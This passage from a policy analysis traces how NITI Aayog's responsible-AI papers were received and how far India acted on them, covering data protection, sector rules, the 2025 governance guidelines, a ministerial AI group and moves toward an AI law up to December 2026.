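NITI Aayog did more to address the overlap. Part 2 gives the Council a supporting role alongside the sectoral regulators, and a diagram divides the work into regulation, policy, procurement and awareness. It does not explain who would decide if the Council and a regulator disagreed. Presumably the regulator would, since the Council could only advise.

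The other complaint was about remedies. SFLC.in told NITI Aayog that neither 2020 draft made clear what a citizen could do after an AI system caused harm. Under the self-assessment guide in the July draft, developers were to set up a complaints process, but an injured person could not force them to. NITI Aayog then added redress and compensation to the principles in Part 1, and in Part 2 it proposed campaigns to tell people about their rights and where to complain. These were improvements, but a person still could not sue for breach of a principle, and the Council would not hear complaints.

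The Centre for Communication Governance had more concrete ideas. Kakkar and Singh drew on the centre's September 2020 response to NITI Aayog in *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*. They suggested an AI ombudsperson, or a guided complaints process like the one Indians use to request official information, but Part 2 includes neither.

### The principles and the people they protect

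The constitutional basis of the principles was popular. Mohandas and colleagues called the July 2020 draft the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights, rather than vaguely to "ethical AI" as earlier ones had. Kakkar and Singh wanted the same foundation for the telecom department's plans. They also wanted one framework for all sectors, because regulators working separately could produce conflicting principles. NITI Aayog addressed this risk with a shared list of principles and a Council to encourage consistency, a looser arrangement than a single regulatory framework.

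Mohandas and colleagues criticised the word "users" in the July draft, where NITI Aayog asked whether "users" could understand why an AI system had made a decision. They argued that the user of a facial recognition system is the police officer, while the person with most to lose is the one whose face is scanned. An explanation that satisfies the officer may never reach that person. In Part 2, NITI Aayog changed "users" to "relevant stakeholders" in the same question and listed people affected by a decision separately from users. The new wording resolves the problem, whether or not the comment prompted it.

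Mohandas and colleagues also thought that explanations were not enough when the state uses AI on people who have little power to object. They argued that a person or public body should make the final decision, with the system only assisting. In Part 2, NITI Aayog wanted users to know a system's limitations so that they would intervene at the right time, which means the software makes the decisions until somebody notices a mistake.

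Two groups raised the issue of accessibility. SFLC.in (2020) thought the July draft focused on AI's potential harms and neglected its uses for people with disabilities, older people and children with special needs. Mohandas and colleagues mentioned voice interfaces and support for several languages, and asked for complaints systems that people could use without digital tools. In Part 2, NITI Aayog supported work on Indian-language tools but made no proposals specifically for people with disabilities.

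### Should some uses wait?

Rights groups wanted limits on certain uses of AI, particularly by the state. Mohandas and colleagues asked NITI Aayog to consider a moratorium on uses with a high potential for harm and unpredictable effects, including policing and judicial functions, until the effects were known. Kakkar and Singh proposed a higher regulatory threshold for government AI, citing welfare payments, surveillance, law enforcement and criminal sentencing. The Internet Freedom Foundation asked for restrictions on certain uses, depending on a risk assessment.

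In Part 2, NITI Aayog chose sandboxes and other supervised trials over a moratorium. The argument for this is that trials can produce knowledge that regulators would only wait for under a moratorium. But trials need participants, and a person walking through a district where the police are testing facial recognition can't opt out the way a bank customer can decline to try a new app.

This worry goes back to the 2018 strategy. Aneja (2019), in *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy*, described India's ambition to lead by testing and deploying AI for the problems of the global south. Abraham and colleagues had already objected to calling India an "ideal test-bed" when it had no comprehensive privacy law. Sandboxes only partly address these concerns, because they add supervision but can also relax the rules. For example, NITI Aayog noted in Part 2 that the draft data protection bill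 provided for an AI sandbox in a lenient regulatory environment.

Surveillance was another early complaint. The 2018 strategy suggested that smart cities could use advanced surveillance and social media monitoring to keep the public safe. Abraham and colleagues thought this conflicted with due process and the rule that police need reasonable suspicion. The 2021 papers did not settle the matter. In Part 2, NITI Aayog cited a court's discussion of using facial recognition to find missing persons as an example of AI upholding rights, but elsewhere it warned that the technology could be biased.

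In November 2022, NITI Aayog took public comments on a third paper in the series, about facial recognition. Its case study was Digi Yatra, a civil aviation ministry programme that uses the technology at airports. The Internet Freedom Foundation prepared its response with Anupam Guha of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay (Jain (2022)). The news site MediaNama reported that the foundation criticised the paper for not addressing the threat from police use, and also found faults in Digi Yatra. The Data Security Council of India was "broadly supportive" but wanted further safeguards and clarification (DSCI (2025)). Digi Yatra was a fairly easy case for the principles, because the hardest questions about facial recognition concern people who never signed up for it.

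### Short deadlines and slides

Abraham and colleagues complained that NITI Aayog had released the 2018 strategy quietly and without inviting public comments.

NITI Aayog invited comments on the July 2020 draft but at first allowed less than two weeks, until 10 August. SFLC.in (2020) wrote to NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, to request an extension to at least 29 August, citing the government's Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy, which sets a 30-day period. NITI Aayog eventually extended the deadline to 28 August. It is debatable whether the policy applied, since NITI Aayog was not proposing a law, but 30 days is a modest request for a paper meant to guide a whole country.

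The same thing happened in November. The first deadline, 15 December, gave the public 27 days to comment, and NASSCOM's members had only two weeks to send NASSCOM their views. NITI Aayog then extended the deadline to 15 January 2021, for a total of 58 days, but as in the earlier case, people had already started work on the shorter timetable.

SFLC.in also objected that the November draft was a PowerPoint presentation and asked for a full document. Both 2020 drafts were slide decks, which left little room for reasons or definitions. The final papers were in full prose, but by then the comment periods had closed.

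SFLC.in's complaint that NITI Aayog had not named its experts fared better, as the papers list contributors from the November draft onwards. However, Part 2 does not list the public submissions or explain why NITI Aayog accepted some suggestions and rejected others.

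## Which recommendations did the government carry out?

Parliament passed the data protection law that NITI Aayog had asked for in 2018, and some sectoral regulators have written rules for AI. The government has not created the proposed Council for Ethics and Technology. Its main statement of AI policy, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), does not make responsible AI practices compulsory in public procurement or list high-risk uses.

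| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data protection law | Passed in August 2023, with most duties starting in May 2027 under the rules of November 2025 |
| Council for Ethics and Technology | Not created. A ministerial group and an expert committee, both dating from April 2026, cover some of its tasks |
| Mandatory practices in public procurement | No general duty in the 2025 guidelines, which propose training for officials who buy AI |
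| List of high-risk uses | None in the 2025 guidelines, which call for a risk classification framework |
| Sector rules | Some binding rules in finance, mostly guidance elsewhere |

### Data protection and sector rules

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent for many uses of personal data and provides for a board that can fine companies. The Act was not yet in force when MeitY released the 2025 guidelines on 5 November 2025. The government issued the detailed rules later that month and gave companies 18 months before most duties apply. Most duties will therefore begin almost nine years after the 2018 strategy.

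The Act leaves two gaps that matter for AI. It does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, and the committee that drafted the 2025 guidelines listed the use of public data to train AI models as unresolved. The Act also lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order, so it may do little about the police uses that most worried rights groups.

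Regulators have gone furthest in finance. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use. A Reserve Bank of India committee recommended in August 2025 that financial firms adopt board-approved AI policies and report AI failures. Outside finance, the sector measures that MeitY lists are mostly guidance. For example, the Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines call for bias audits and independent ethics review, and the telecom standards body has a voluntary standard for testing fairness.

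Private hiring still has no regulator of its own. The 2025 guidelines name four laws that could apply when recruitment software discriminates. These cover disability, transgender identity, sex discrimination in pay and recruitment, and offences against members of Scheduled Castes and Tribes. None of them deals with religion, so none would help an applicant whom the software rejects for having a Muslim name.

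### High-risk uses and public procurement

In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), which publishes official statements, wrote that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". That is a generous reading, because the guidelines are not binding and do not specify which systems are high-risk. Their firmest statement is that high-risk uses in sensitive sectors "may require additional safeguards", which is no stronger than the "may mandate" of Part 2.

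The guidelines sort risks into six kinds of harm, including malicious use, bias and loss of control, but a hospital can't tell from these whether its diagnostic software counts as high-risk. The drafting committee left that decision to a future classification framework for India, based on evidence of actual harm. It proposed a national database of AI incidents to collect the evidence, and wanted firms to be able to report their own failures without fear of penalties.

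The committee observed that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate the AI they buy, and recommended training them. It did not adopt NITI Aayog's proposal to make responsible practices a condition of sale, so safeguards like those in the PM-JAY fraud contract still depend on the public body that writes the tender.

### A minister in the chair

On 13 April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group. Under the ministry's order, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the group must coordinate policy across ministries and regulators and issue guidelines on holding firms accountable. These tasks overlap with those of the Council for Ethics and Technology, but the membership is very different. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* names the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as chair, and a junior minister and senior officials, including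 NITI Aayog's chief executive, as members.

NITI Aayog had wanted an independent body. The new group answers to a minister whose department also promotes the AI industry, and it seems unlikely to criticise a government system publicly. Unlike the Council, though, it has a minister who can press other departments to act. The 2025 guidelines had proposed a slightly different group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser and including regulators.

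The group's advisory body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, is the closest equivalent to the Council. Its members come from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). NITI Aayog had also wanted civil society, the humanities and the social sciences represented on the Council. The guidelines assign other parts of the Council's planned work, such as drafting standards and running training, to the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2025 that tests AI systems and advises regulators.

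### Facial recognition at airports

NITI Aayog first tested its principles on a real system in November 2022, with the discussion paper *Responsible AI for All: Adopting the Framework*. The paper examined Digi Yatra, in which passengers register a photo and an identity document in an app, and airport cameras then compare their faces with the photo. The scheme is voluntary. Security staff still check the documents of passengers who do not opt in, according to Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues*.

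Digi Yatra's policy required airports to delete facial data 24 hours after departure, but in the paper NITI Aayog asked for equally clear rules for other passenger information and for facial data held in other databases. It also called on the government to bring in a codified data protection regime "at the earliest", with rigorous standards for storing sensitive biometric data, according to Zee Business' *Government needs to bring codified data protection regime at earliest*.

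A later version, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), lists technical and legal risks in its annexes. Facial recognition can fail if staff have too little training or someone has altered an image, and errors are hard to challenge because the systems are opaque. The annexes also discuss anonymity as part of the right to privacy.

It is difficult to show that the paper changed anything. The government published its draft data protection bill in the same month as the paper's first version, so NITI Aayog can hardly have prompted the law that Parliament passed nine months later. In a white paper version, NITI Aayog also assigned responsibility for the findings "completely" to the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, which had prepared the report.

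### A permission rule that lasted two weeks

By then, chatbots had shown the limits of Part 1's focus on narrow AI. The industry body NASSCOM acted before the government, publishing voluntary guidelines for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in June 2023. Under these guidelines, developers should assess risks throughout a system's life and disclose information about the data used to develop it.

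MeitY then took a much stricter approach in an advisory on 1 March 2024, which told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report back within 15 days. Start-ups protested, and a junior minister replied within days that the rule was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that kept the labels but dropped the permission requirement.

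The first version did not define an unreliable model, although every language model makes mistakes. It also applied the same condition to a homework helper as to a medical chatbot, contrary to the risk-based approach in Part 2. The 2025 guidelines tell regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary".

### What the 2025 guidelines kept

The guidelines began with a high-level advisory group that the government set up in 2023. A subcommittee of the group wrote a draft report, which MeitY opened for comment in January 2025. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. A new committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reviewed the comments and wrote the final text. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) called the result "a significantly changed revision" of the January draft.

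The guidelines have seven principles, called *sutras*. The committee adapted them from the Reserve Bank committee's report on AI in finance, not from Part 1, which also has seven principles.

| Part 1 (2021) | Nearest principle in the 2025 guidelines | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Adds the environment, drops compensation |
| Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity | Merges two principles |
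| Privacy and security | None for privacy | Leaves privacy to data protection law and technical tools |
| Transparency | Understandable by Design | Asks for explanations that users and regulators can follow |
| Accountability | Accountability | Assigns responsibility by function, risk and care taken |
| Positive human values | People First | Asks for human oversight and, where possible, final human control |
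| None | Trust is the Foundation | New |
| None | Innovation over Restraint | New |

The last addition puts responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint" when other things are equal, a preference that Part 1 did not include. The guidelines also drop constitutional morality. They mention constitutional provisions as part of existing law but do not derive the principles from them.

People First improves on Part 2. It comes close to what the Centre for Internet and Society requested in 2018 and 2020, and the guidelines recommend that the government "require" human oversight, especially in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure.

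The approach to liability resembles that of the 2018 strategy. A firm's responsibility would depend partly on whether it had taken due care, and the committee noted the Reserve Bank committee's call for tolerance towards a firm's first mistake. Neither document explains who should compensate people harmed by such a mistake.

The guidelines do not cite Part 1 or Part 2. The only NITI Aayog publication they cite is a 2020 paper on data sharing, and their example of responsible AI principles is a NASSCOM playbook for developers. The committee must have known about the papers, because Ravindran and his team had contributed to both, according to CeRAI's *Responsible AI policy*. Two other members, Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, were fellows of NITI Aayog, and Ghosh had led NASSCOM until 2024.

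Groups outside government still used the papers. When MeitY asked for comments on the subcommittee's report in 2025, the Internet Freedom Foundation and IT for Change, a research and advocacy group in Bengaluru, both cited NITI Aayog's principles. The principles gave critics a standard that was harder for a ministry to dismiss as unsuited to India than a foreign law, because the government's own think tank had written it.

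### The argument for voluntary commitments

Mohanty, a technology lawyer, examined voluntary measures in *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, a paper that the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras published in April 2025. The 2025 guidelines cite it twice, once on the benefits of these measures and once on how to hold firms to them.

The guidelines' case for voluntary codes is reasonable, because such codes can change as quickly as the technology does and spare small firms the cost of compliance while the industry is young. Regulators can also learn from them which tests work before making any compulsory. The long wait for the data protection law supports this case, since a commitment that firms adopt now may do more good over the next few years than a statute that takes nine years to apply.

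MeitY also addressed the common objection that firms have no reason to keep their promises. The guidelines suggest rewarding firms with official certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, and giving some legal immunity to those that published what they tested and what risks they observed. Pressure to comply would come from transparency reports, outside audits, parliamentary hearings and competitors who report violations.

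These incentives would probably work best on firms that want government approval or have a reputation to protect. A small lender that buys a cheap scoring tool and never advertises its use of AI has little to gain from a certificate, and its customers may not know they have anything to complain about. The committee seems to have recognised this problem. It recommended that the government "mandate" complaints systems, and it expected regulators to make some voluntary measures binding as the industry matured. NITI Aayog had expected a similar progression in its November 2020 draft.

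Even NASSCOM now wants more than general principles. At a meeting with the UN human rights office in June 2026, it said the next phase of governance "must be rooted in practical implementation", as quoted in IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026), but it did not ask for a law.

### Towards an AI law

The 2025 guidelines said India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", and the government repeated this to the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025. In February 2026 it used an existing law to amend the binding rules for online platforms. The amended rules define AI-generated content and require platforms to remove it within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. Routine editing and good-faith educational work are exempt.

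These rules cover deepfakes and other synthetic media. They do not help people denied a loan, a job or a welfare payment by an algorithm, and those were the harms that most concerned NITI Aayog in Part 1.

Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that, by the end of April, officials expected the new ministerial group to push for a single legal framework covering all companies that offer AI in India, including chatbot developers. On 3 July, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", but he gave no date for a bill (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

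Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety, but said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for the risks (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). On 23 October he said the risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain what had changed since December.

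The content of any AI law is still undecided. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that India should borrow the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act and hold the state to the same standard as business. The government would find the second proposal harder to accept, since it would restrict the government's own use of AI in policing and welfare.

The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December 2026, a month after the minister's deadline. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). On that date India had binding rules on synthetic media and on some uses of AI in finance, but no general AI law.
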